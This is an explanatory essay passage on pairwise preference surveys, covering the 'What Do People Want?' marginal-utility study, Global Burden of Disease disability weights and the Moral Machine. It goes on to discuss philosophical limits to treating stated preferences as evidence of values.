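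Even with a perfect sampling method, someone must decide whom the sample should represent. For the clinic, this could be everyone in the town, only the patients, or the taxpayers who fund it, and each group may value short waits differently. The Pittsburgh food charity drew its few dozen voters from the organisations that give and receive the food, the volunteers who deliver it and its own staff, without trying to represent the city. These voters knew the work well, but their answers reflect their own values, which may differ from those of the families who eat the food.

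## Which outcomes people prefer, and what explains it

Visitors to the Moral Machine and respondents in the kidney surveys chose what should happen to strangers. Economists use the same kind of question to find out what people want for themselves, which governments also have practical reasons to know. In 2011 the UK's statistics office began asking a large sample of adults how satisfied they were with their lives, how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before, and how worthwhile they found the things they did. In a 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors doubted that these four questions, or any small number taken from the academic literature, are enough to measure well-being.

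### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

If people wanted only to be happy, one question about happiness would be enough to learn which option they prefer. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) with hypothetical choices, such as between more sleep and more income, or between low rent and a short commute. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them higher subjective well-being, meaning how well their lives would go by their own account.

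People usually chose the option they expected to give them greater well-being. The exceptions followed a pattern, which careless answering alone would not produce. Even among options they expected to bring the same well-being, people's choices depended on how they thought each would affect their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. A question about happiness therefore misses some of what people want, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much they value each of the things it misses.

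In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012, published in a journal in 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues estimated the marginal utility of 136 aspects of well-being, meaning the extra utility a person gets from a little more of each. They compiled the aspects from major works in philosophy, psychology and economics, then showed about 4,600 Americans pairs of options that differed in a few of them. As in a conjoint survey, a computer randomly chose which aspects differed and by how much.

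Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the highest marginal utilities. But several less commonly measured aspects ranked at least as high, including the well-being of one's family, financial and physical security, morality and meaning, and freedom of choice.

In some questions, respondents voted between two policies that would affect everyone in the country. They again valued the same aspects highly, along with political rights, the morality of other people, and compassion towards the poor. Respondents wanted somewhat different things as voters than as private individuals, which supports Tsuchiya and Watson's view that a survey has to give people a clear role.

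The 2014 study described differences between options in words such as "slightly higher", which may mean more for one aspect than for another. It also did not ask respondents what they already had, and its model assumed that everyone had the same preferences.

### One more point of what?

*What Do People Want?* was designed to remove these limitations. Respondents first rate three aspects of their lives over the past year, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). They then make six choices between changes in those aspects. For example, someone who rated her family's happiness at 58 and the honouring of her traditions at 68 might choose between raising the first to 62 and raising the second to 73. Each change is a random whole number of points from 1 to 8. In about half of the sets, both aspects get worse instead, and she picks the loss she minds less. She has to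 assume that nothing else in her life changes.

The researchers selected 126 aspects from more than 2,000. Some are common in research or official statistics, and others, such as getting enough sleep, come up in everyday decisions. The rest help cover as much as possible of what anyone might care about.

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reports a sample of 3,358 people and over a million choices, but its main estimates use only the 574,282 choices made by the 896 people who judged all 126 aspects. The revised version counts only those 896 people, who were Americans on Mechanical Turk in 2022. Compared with the US population, the survey's respondents were more often under 50 and college-educated, and less often Black, Hispanic or rich.

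In the model, a person picks the larger gain in utility, which is the marginal utility of an aspect multiplied by the number of points it changes. With random error, the probability that she picks the change in aspect j over the change in aspect k is

P(j over k) = Φ[(m(j) − m(k) + ln(d(j)/d(k))) / s].

Here m is the logarithm of an aspect's marginal utility, d is the number of points by which the aspect changes, s is the spread of her errors, and Φ(x) is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of x. The model is hierarchical, so each person has her own marginal utilities and s.

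Suppose a point of life satisfaction is worth twice as much to someone as a point of sleep, and her s is 1. If she must choose between a 4-point gain in life satisfaction and a 4-point gain in sleep, she chooses life satisfaction 76% of the time. If the gains are 8 points in life satisfaction and 4 in sleep, she chooses life satisfaction 92% of the time. If they are 4 points in life satisfaction and 8 in sleep, they are worth the same to her, and she chooses each half the time.

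That last case shows how varying the size of the changes lets the researchers separate the ratio of two marginal utilities from the noise. A careless respondent's choices are less predictable than a careful one's, but carelessness does not move the point at which they split evenly. She therefore does not seem to have weaker preferences, as she would in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Family, money and health

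The revised paper concludes that respondents value family, money and health most, "not necessarily in this order". In conference slides from January 2025, Benjamin and colleagues listed the ten aspects with the highest marginal utilities. Children's health came first, followed by a partner's health, the health of parents and siblings, the most important people in one's life still being alive, and one's children being able to live happy lives. The other five also concerned the family's well-being or the ability to protect loved ones.

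A point of children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a point of an average aspect. Other aspects of family, money and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction was worth about twice the average, and happiness and similar measures 1.6 to 2 times. These multiples come from the first version. The figures for children come only from parents, and those for partners only from people who have one.

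The researchers also used a computer to group the aspects by the meaning of their descriptions. The table shows the average for some of these groups.

| Group | Number of aspects | Marginal utility (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 17 | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 7 | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 13 | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 3 | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 8 | 0.24 |
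| Social trust | 4 | 0.21 |

The first version presents the life satisfaction result as a challenge to theories that put life satisfaction at the centre of well-being. But respondents had to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same. Normally, people become more satisfied with their lives because their health, marriage or finances improve. If none of these change, only the feeling of satisfaction increases, and people may reasonably value that less than a healthier child. The result shows that people want more than the feeling, but it doesn't show that a life satisfaction question is a poor summary of how their lives are going. The revised abstract is milder and calls happiness, life satisfaction and meaning "all important".

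The instructions also affect what the low values for social trust and social justice mean. According to the *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (2026), respondents had to judge public matters, such as trust in the courts, only by what they would mean for themselves and their loved ones. To make this clear, they were asked to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets that differed only in that aspect. Both planets would exist either way, so their choice could not help or harm anyone else.

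The instructions told people to leave altruism out, so the first version goes too far in interpreting the low values for public matters as a sign that altruistic concerns matter much less when people have to trade them off against family and security. The policy questions in the 2014 study came without that instruction, and concern for the poor ranked high in them. However, the instructions do not explain the low value of personal virtues such as "You feeling generous", which came 107th out of 126.

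Money ranks lower in another recent survey. The full title of a preprint by Lomas, Felton and colleagues (2026), which begins *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships*, puts religion or spirituality and money after those five. The preprint covers 22 countries, so part of the difference may be cultural. The two results are also compatible, because marginal utility measures the value of having a bit more of something, and many people may feel that they already have a good character but not enough money.

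Benjamin and colleagues checked this distinction by asking some respondents to rate aspects directly. Rated importance had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of an aspect's estimated marginal utility. The correlation was 0.93 when the question was how much people would give up for more of an aspect. Simple ratings therefore put aspects in a similar order but make the differences between them look much smaller. An increase of one standard unit in rated importance corresponded to a marginal utility about 4.4 times as high.

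### Why the unit matters

The first version's figures imply that, for the typical parent, one point of children's health is worth about 33 points of life satisfaction (67 / 2).

No one in the survey faced such a choice, since no aspect changed by more than 8 points. Eight points of life satisfaction are worth 16 on this scale, and one point of children's health is worth 67, so the typical parent should prefer the health gain in every pairing of the two. The survey therefore could not show the point at which she would switch. The estimate of 33 depends on how often people nevertheless chose life satisfaction, on comparisons with other aspects, and on the assumption that errors follow a normal curve. As with any near-unanimous choice, which option people prefer is much more certain than how strongly they prefer it.

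The model also holds only for small changes. Someone whose life satisfaction rose by 33 points would probably value the last few points less than the first. It is safer to state the same exchange rate as 3 points of life satisfaction for about a tenth of a point of children's health.

An aspect's value relative to the average depends on which other aspects are on the list, because the average is the geometric mean of all 126 marginal utilities. If the researchers had added twenty more aspects that people cared little about, like "You feeling stylish", the average would have fallen. Children's health might then have been 80 times the average instead of 67, without any change in what parents want. The ratio of 33 between children's health and life satisfaction would have stayed the same.

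Points are a problem too, because a point of one aspect may be a bigger change than a point of another. In the paper's analogy, whether people value watermelons more than grapes depends on whether one counts pieces or pounds. The lowest level of a child's health is presumably close to death, while the lowest level of stylishness is a bad outfit. Moving one per cent of the way from worst to best is therefore a much bigger change for a child's health, which accounts for some of its high value.

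Benjamin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings of an aspect differ, as the unit. Changing the unit can reverse the order of two aspects. Suppose a point of sleep is worth 2 and a point of social standing is worth 1, but the standard deviation is 10 points for sleep and 25 for standing. One standard deviation of sleep is then worth 20, and one of standing is worth 25. In the actual data, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.992), because the marginal utilities differ far more than the standard deviations do. Readers can therefore trust the ranking more than any particular estimate of how many times more one aspect is worth than another.

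### Having little of something, or caring about it more

Someone may value another point of security highly because she has little of it or because she cares about it more than other people do. The survey recorded both what people have and what they choose, which provides some evidence about which reason applies.

Suppose Ella rates her feelings of security at 80 and her feelings of excitement at 60, while Frank rates his at 60 and 80. One explanation is that they have the same opportunities but different tastes. For instance, both could have any combination in which the squares of the two ratings add up to 10,000. The more security a person has, the more excitement they must then give up to gain another point of it. Ella would have to give up 80/60, or 1.33, points of excitement, and Frank 60/80, or 0.75. If each has chosen the combination they like best, another point of security must be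 worth about as much to them as the excitement they would give up for it. Ella therefore values another point of security more than Frank does, even though she already has more security.

Alternatively, Ella and Frank have the same tastes but different opportunities, perhaps because only Ella has a permanent job. If both value an extra point of security at their excitement divided by their security, that point is worth 0.75 points of excitement to Ella and 1.33 to Frank.

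| Why they differ | Value of a point of security to Ella (who has 80) | Value to Frank (who has 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes | 1.33 points of excitement | 0.75 points of excitement |
| Different opportunities | 0.75 points of excitement | 1.33 points of excitement |

People who have more of an aspect should value another point of it more if people differ mainly in taste, and less if they differ mainly in opportunity. Benjamin and colleagues call these differences in demand and supply, respectively.

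For each of 16 core aspects, respondents were divided into five groups by their current level, and the groups' average marginal utilities were compared. People with less of an aspect often valued a further point more, which suggests that they had less because of limits on what they could obtain. This pattern was especially clear for many aspects of health and finances. It was flat or reversed for some other aspects, where differences in taste seem to matter more.

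To check this explanation, the researchers asked respondents whether people who don't care much about getting more of an aspect already have plenty of it or don't value it. Marginal utility tended to fall more steeply with level for aspects where "already have plenty" was the more common answer. The correlation was 0.41, which clearly supports the explanation, but these judgments account for only about 17% of the differences in steepness.

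Differences in how people use the rating scale are another possible cause. Two people in equally good health may rate it at 50 and 80, and one point may represent a larger change for one than for the other. The survey included questions to detect these differences, but the first version of the paper does not use them.

If the explanation is right, it matters for policy. Help would greatly benefit someone who has little financial security because she cannot get more, but not someone who has little excitement because she prefers a quiet life.

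The psychologist Laura Carstensen's theory predicts that people who expect to have less time left will care more about calm and close relationships. Older respondents did place more value on a one-point improvement in physical health, as one would expect if their health was declining. But the value respondents placed on feeling calm, being free of stress and spending time with loved ones hardly varied with age. Older people may live differently from younger people partly because their circumstances have changed, rather than because they want different things.

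### The respectable answer

Children's health came first and status was near the bottom, as one would expect if respondents wanted to make a good impression. A parent who puts earning more than her neighbours ahead of her child's health looks bad, even in an anonymous survey.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked people whether someone would play down how much they wanted each aspect to avoid looking bad. Aspects that were more embarrassing to want had lower marginal utilities. In the first version of the paper, this measure explained 15% of the variation between aspects.

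The effect is still large at the extremes. The fitted line predicts that the logarithm of marginal utility differs by 2.69, a factor of nearly 15 in marginal utility, between the least embarrassing wish, such as children's health, and the most embarrassing, having a higher income than other people. Removing this effect considerably reduces the gap between children's health and relative income but barely changes the overall order (a rank correlation of 0.94).

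This correction for social desirability may remove too much, because it does not separate socially approved preferences that people actually hold from those they only pretend to hold. For example, parents are supposed to want their children to be healthy, but nearly all of them do want it. The revised version therefore reports a range, from uncorrected estimates to corrected ones that probably overcorrect.

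The correction may also miss people exaggerating their admirable wishes, since the question was about hiding embarrassing ones. But exaggeration should have raised the value of feeling generous and doing one's duty, and both were in the bottom quarter of the list.

People may understate their interest in status, because predicted social status helped to explain which option people chose in the earlier experiment on happiness and choice. Someone can choose a better-paid job with status in mind and not say so, whereas a direct choice between status and family makes the motive obvious. But status could also have a small influence on many decisions like the choice of a job and still matter little to people compared with their family's health.

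*The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025), a review of the evidence on social desirability bias, warns that other common methods for reducing the bias can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* partly defends respectable answers. It calls the assumption that stated preferences are unbiased "surely wrong", because hypothetical choices differ from real ones in known ways. But some people argue that a calm, hypothetical choice shows the preferences a person would like to have, without prejudices or momentary emotions, and that these are the better guide to her welfare. This defence works for a parent who sincerely wants to put her child before her status but sometimes fails to, but not for one who only wants the researcher to think she does.

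### Why people differ more than groups do

Preferences varied a great deal from person to person but little between demographic groups. Even for the standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction, on which people agreed most, someone one standard deviation above the average valued a point about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as the average person did. The averages for men and women were nearly the same for almost every aspect, and the only notable difference was that women put a higher value on not feeling anxious. Preferences did not differ significantly by education or systematically by income.

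An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the logarithm of the value people place on sleep has a standard deviation of 0.9 among men and among women, and the women's average is 0.2 higher. A typical woman then values sleep about 22% more than a typical man. But a man one standard deviation above the male average values it about two and a half times as much as the typical man. A randomly chosen woman would value sleep more than a randomly chosen man only 56% of the time.

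Demographic labels are poor predictors of most of the things that affect marginal utility. Women of the same age and income differ in how well they sleep, how secure their jobs are, and how much they care about sleep and job security. When researchers average over a group, most of these differences cancel out.

The averages differed where a label is closely connected to people's circumstances or convictions. Unemployed people placed more value on not feeling anxious, and Black respondents on not being discriminated against. Democrats cared more about women being treated fairly, and Republicans cared more about their culture and traditions being honoured. Parents and people with partners valued several aspects of family life more than others did.

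The method may make groups look somewhat more alike than they are. Outside the 16 core aspects, most aspects came up in only about four of each person's choices. With so few answers, the hierarchical model makes individuals look more typical than they are, which also pulls the groups' averages together. The problem is smaller for the core aspects, which include happiness, life satisfaction and physical health, because they came up about ten times as often. The similarity between groups is therefore probably mostly real.

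### Judging who is healthier

A pairwise survey can ask for a judgment instead of a preference. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury, does this to compare conditions as different as deafness and back pain. It gives each condition a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss as great as death). If 100 people live for a year with a condition that has a weight of 0.2, the study counts this as 20 lost years of healthy life.

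Joshua Salomon, Theo Vos and colleagues (2012) estimated such weights for 220 health states in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents heard or read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which was healthier.

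The researchers analysed the answers with a probit regression, which is equivalent to Thurstone's simplest case. The zero point and unit of any such model are arbitrary, so the resulting positions can't show whether a condition is a tenth or half as bad as death.

To anchor the scale, the online survey also asked some people which of two health programmes would produce the greater health benefit. One would save 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other would save a larger number from a condition that is not fatal but lasts for life. If opinions are evenly divided when the second programme helps 5,000 people, then 5,000 cases of the condition are as bad as 1,000 deaths, and the condition's weight is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2.

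The researchers used these answers to convert positions on the pairwise scale into weights. As an invented example, suppose there are two anchored conditions, a mild one with a position of 0 and a weight of 0.05, and a severe one with a position of 3 and a weight of 0.5. The log-odds of these weights, ln(w / (1 − w)), are −2.94 and 0. A third condition with a position of 1.5 is halfway between them, so its log-odds are −1.47, which corresponds to a weight of 0.19. Using log-odds keeps every weight between 0 and 1. It also makes equal steps on the pairwise scale unequal in weight, since the weight halfway between 0.05 and 0.5 is 0.275 rather than 0.19.

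The weights ranged from less than 0.01 for mild anaemia to 0.71 for severe multiple sclerosis and 0.76 for acute schizophrenia. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. In 2013, the health economist Erik Nord criticised the weights for their unclear meaning and said the study overstated international agreement.

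Salomon and colleagues asked who was healthier because they wanted to measure loss of health, not loss of well-being. The two can differ greatly. The inability to have another child received a weight below 0.01, which makes sense for a question about health, because such a person may be perfectly fit. But some couples would give up a great deal to have another child, and in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, many of the most valued aspects of life were about family. Someone might also judge a rich man with diabetes less healthy than a lonely man without it, and still prefer the rich man's life.

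A disability weight is also the same for everyone with the condition, whereas the marginal utility of health depends on how healthy a person already is and what else she wants. Parents may care far more about their own child's asthma than about a stranger's, even though the two children are equally ill.

The anchoring question reintroduces some of these other considerations. Although it is about health benefits, a respondent who compares saving lives with preventing illness may also think about fairness, or about the families of those who would die. Judgments about who is healthier determine each condition's position relative to the others, but its distance from death depends on a question that is closer to a choice between policies.

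The description of a condition can blur the distinction further. In the first study, complete hearing loss had a weight of only 0.033. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015), Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues used a fuller description that mentioned difficulty communicating with others and the worry and loneliness this can cause, and the weight rose to 0.215. The respondents to the first version may not have thought of these consequences. But loneliness makes a life worse without necessarily making a person less healthy, so the new weight may include some of the loss of well-being that the question about health was supposed to leave out.

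## Whether preferences show what a group values

Researchers use a pairwise survey to support a claim about values in two steps. They infer what people prefer from what they choose, and then take those preferences to show what the group values, or even what someone ought to do. Misleading questions and false beliefs can cause errors in the first step, but the second can go wrong even if the researchers know exactly what everyone prefers.

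*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that social status had an effect of 35 percentage points in the Moral Machine, which means users spared executives over homeless people about two-thirds of the time. On the sliders that followed, users asked for equal treatment. Even if a careful survey confirmed the preference for executives in some country, we would still have to ask whether people there think an executive's life is worth more, and whether carmakers should program cars accordingly.

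### Why preferences deserve weight

People usually know their own lives best. A resident knows better than the council how much a six-week wait would bother her, and it would be disrespectful to overrule her on the grounds that she ought to be more patient. She also has a claim to influence the rules she will live under. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, therefore count public support as a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

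Rules also need public acceptance to work. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public disliked the answer and refused to use the cars. But a survey about strangers can't show which rules people will accept, because people may approve of a rule and still reject it when it puts them at risk. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 76% of people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible. When the same people rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to one that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

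Experts also don't agree on a ranking that everyone could adopt instead. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Utilitarians, who want the best overall outcome, say we must divert it. Some philosophers say that killing the one is wrong whatever the benefit, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. A government that wants to follow the experts therefore has to choose between them. Paulo and colleagues add that philosophers' intuitions may be no more reliable than other people's. They cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that made people less sensitive to the order and wording of moral questions.

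The philosopher John Harris considers the Moral Machine useless. He compares it to asking people whether they would like the world to be flat in order to find out if it is. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong about morality, but so can philosophers. They add that democracies routinely turn majority preferences into law, within the limits set by constitutional rights. They also cite the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice must partly fit what ordinary people believe about justice. These replies show that public opinion is relevant, but not that majority support makes a rule right.

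Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of ethical policy, and that policymakers need not let cars favour executives over homeless people. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team call the role of such data "modest yet valuable" and suggest using it to break ties. For example, the German ethics commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. These recommendations conflict when a car can save five people by hitting one, and the public's strong preference for saving more lives could break the tie. No such conflict arises over social status, because the commission rejected all distinctions based on personal features.

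### Commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people do not always choose what is best for themselves. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three motives he distinguished: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage that illustrates the last two with torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it does not make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from commitment.

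Suppose the resident with a painful hip chooses Plan A, with its longer wait, because she thinks it would be wrong to leave 100 people untreated. A researcher who assumes that people choose what is best for them will conclude that Plan A would make her better off, but it would give her four more weeks of pain. Sen describes commitment like hers as breaking the link between what a person chooses and her own welfare.

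This is a serious problem for anyone who uses choices to measure welfare. It is less serious for someone who wants to know what people value, because a choice against one's own interests is fairly good evidence of one's values. If a preference reflects every consideration a person finds relevant, as Hausman recommends, it already includes her commitments. The survey still can't separate her commitments from her interests, and a council may want to treat the two differently. It might ask her to wait longer in exchange for a later benefit, but it can't compensate her in the same way for a decision she thinks is unjust.

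Moral Machine users had nothing personal at stake, so their choices about status provide little evidence about their own welfare. But a user may feel drawn to save an executive and also be committed to treating people equally, and a forced choice records only which of these the user acted on.

### Adaptive preferences

People can also stop wanting things they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this in his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has shaped those wants.

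Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women in India. One of her examples is a woman who carried bricks at a kiln for years, earning less than the men, and accepted this as the way things were. In a pairwise survey, she might give equal pay a low weight.

In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, people who had less of something often valued an improvement in it more, especially in health and finances. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because people who have little of something stop caring about it. A researcher could mistake adaptation for a difference in taste and conclude that equal pay would do little good for a woman who has stopped caring about it.

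However, some adaptation is healthy. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has not been wronged, and it would be odd to insist she really prefers running. Elster therefore distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from a deliberate change in what she wants. The distinction helps, but the two are hard to tell apart in a survey. We also need a view about what is just before we can call the brick carrier's preference a product of injustice.

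The preference for high-status people may also be a product of circumstances. Across 98 countries, Awad and colleagues found that it was stronger where incomes were more unequal. They suggest two explanations, and the correlation fits both. People who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral preferences, or a country's norms about equality may affect both its income gap and its people's answers. In the first case, a car that followed the preference would add to the inequality that produced it. In the second, the answers would be some evidence of what people there believe.

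### Prejudiced and malicious preferences

Counting every preference means counting a sadist's wish to see someone suffer. John Harsanyi, whose theorem researchers use to justify averaging utilities, wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it need not satisfy preferences that come from ill will. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". He pointed out that people do some of it themselves when they have to defend their wishes in public, because "I dislike those people" won't persuade others.

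The Moral Machine's designers screened out some preferences before collecting any data by not asking about race or nationality. Savulescu and colleagues note that smaller studies have found people favouring their compatriots and sometimes discriminating by race. They argue that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should not influence policy, however strong it is. The designers did include social status, then told policymakers they could ignore the preference it revealed.

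Harsanyi's list does not clearly exclude the preference for saving people of higher status, because a filter for malice misses ordinary prejudice. Someone who saves an executive over a homeless person need not wish homeless people any harm, and may simply think that the executive has employees who rely on her. Harsanyi later proposed a broader rule that would exclude all preferences about other people's lives. Every Moral Machine dilemma is about strangers, so this rule would remove all the data, including the preferences for saving children and for saving more lives.

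### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences represent values poorly even when nobody is malicious or misinformed. They call "preference" a thin concept because it means only that one option ranks above another. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are thick because they also describe what is good about something. In their view, people first evaluate the options using several such concepts, then weigh the results against one another if they can, and then decide. A pairwise survey records only the decision, so the researcher has to guess which concepts people used and how they weighed the results.

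Suppose three people all save an executive over a homeless person. Nora assumes that more people depend on the executive, Priya assumes that the executive will live longer, and Omar thinks that successful people deserve more protection. Their reasons lead to different choices in new cases:

| | Executive with no dependants, or homeless parent of three with the same life expectancy | Dying executive who supports a family, or healthy homeless person with no dependants |
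|---|---|---|
| Nora | Homeless parent | Executive |
| Priya | No preference | Homeless person |
| Omar | Executive | Executive |

A model fitted to the original choice would give all three a positive weight on status, but only Omar values status itself.

A better survey could reduce this problem by varying dependants and life expectancy as separate features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many values are not features a researcher can simply list. Whether an action is helpful, for example, depends on what the other person is trying to do. The researcher must also know which reasons matter before choosing the features, so she cannot learn all of those reasons from the survey.

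People's answers also depend on what kind of judgement they think they are making. In another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, but they may not think it should exist, all things considered. The paper concludes that people's stated preferences are usually only information about what they care about.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues go further in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), a review of 94 papers on making AI systems act on human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not specify whose values. They trace this to economics, and object to the use of some form of utility maximisation in 87% of the papers because they think it treats values as fixed, belonging to individuals and reducible to a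 single scale. They prefer the approach of anthropologists such as David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms that their society recognises. Volunteers at a homeless shelter, for instance, express something about the worth of its residents that a choice between two crash victims can't capture.

The percentages probably overstate how common the habit is. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential studies, most of which trained AI systems on human preferences, so the papers in the sample were likely to rely on preferences too. Pairs of readers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The charge that economic theory assumes selfishness does not apply to pairwise surveys in general, because a utility can represent generous preferences as well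 as selfish ones. The objection to treating values as fixed and individual is stronger, because most of these surveys ask people once, alone, and without a chance to hear from those the decision would affect.

### Informed and reflective preferences

A common reply is to count the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and thought carefully. Harsanyi called these a person's true preferences. A researcher can approximate them by correcting people's mistakes, giving them time to think, and asking again.

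In the status case, she could tell people that the executive and the homeless person have the same age, health and number of dependants. Nora and Priya would then have no reason to prefer the executive, but Omar would still save the executive. This reply therefore supports treating the two equally if most people are like Nora and Priya, and sparing executives if most are like Omar. The slider results point towards equal treatment, but those users had received no new information.

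This reply deals well with factual errors, but a prejudice can survive their correction. The researcher could insist that Omar would change his mind if he reflected long enough, but then she is relying on her own view of what he ought to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related problem with adaptive preferences: someone whose wants have changed to fit an oppressive environment may be no less informed than before.

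### Asking for reasons

The researcher could also ask people why they chose as they did. A 2018 article in The Conversation argues that democracy requires citizens to justify their choices to one another, and a count of clicks can't provide those justifications. The article gives the example of an imagined driver who defends her actions in a crash by pointing out that other people would have made the same choice, when we would expect a better reason.

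Nora's and Priya's reasons suggest rules that don't mention status. Nora's rule would favour people with dependants, and Priya's would favour people with more years to live. Either of them might still accept status as a rough substitute, because a car can recognise a business suit more easily than a family. But a suit is weak evidence that someone has children at home, and a rule based on status would not protect the homeless parent whom Nora wants to save. Omar's reason does support a rule about status, but he would have to defend it to people who think that success does not make a life worth more. According to this reply, status should therefore be left out of the car's program unless Omar can make his case, and dependants and life expectancy should be discussed openly.

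People don't always give the real reasons for their choices. Omar might learn to talk about dependants because it sounds better. This matters to a psychologist who wants to explain his choice, but it matters less to a council that wants to know whether there is a good argument for the policy.

### Survey results as one input to moral argument

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure that gives public preferences a role without letting them decide. It adapts John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. Their version starts with the public's judgements:

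1. Screen the data. Remove preferences that depend on wording, passing moods or an unrepresentative sample, and check hypothetical answers against real behaviour where possible.
2. Compare what remains with the main ethical theories and with professional guidelines.
3. Have policymakers, ethicists and members of the public deliberate about a policy, giving more weight to preferences that several theories support.

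They apply this to three of the Moral Machine's preferences. None of the theories they consider supports favouring women over men, so they reject that preference however popular it is. Utilitarianism supports saving more lives, and so does contractualism, which here means choosing the rule you would want if you did not know which person in the crash you would be. A strict Kantian view, which forbids trading one person against another, does not. But the public overwhelmingly favours saving more lives, so this preference has a strong claim to shape policy. Age is less clear, and they suggest that large age differences might count while small ones should not.

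The paper does not apply the procedure to the preference about social status, but that preference would probably fail the screening stage because it disappeared when users answered with a slider. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data robust overall, but they relied mainly on comparisons between groups of users and between pictures and text.

Even if a better survey confirmed the preference, the theories would give it little support. The Kantian view rules it out because someone who didn't know whether she would be the executive or the homeless person would have no reason to want the executive spared for status alone. Utilitarians could argue, as Priya does, that saving the executive might preserve more years of life because homeless people tend to die younger, but this supports a rule about life expectancy rather than status. They would also have to count the harm of telling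 homeless people that every car on the road will sacrifice them first. Under the procedure, cars should therefore ignore status even if most people want them to consider it.

A critic could say that the theories determine the results, rather than the survey. Policymakers reject the public's preferences about sex and status because they conflict with the theories, and the public's preferences about the number of lives mostly match the theories anyway. The survey makes a difference mainly where reasonable theories conflict, as with age, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no formula for those cases. Someone also has to decide which theories count as reasonable. However, the method is less arbitrary than relying on a single theory, and it requires policymakers to state their grounds for overruling people.

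Knowing the public's preference can still be useful to officials who reject it. The Moral Machine team points out in *Behavioral Scientist* that officials who go against public opinion must prepare for the reaction and explain their decision.
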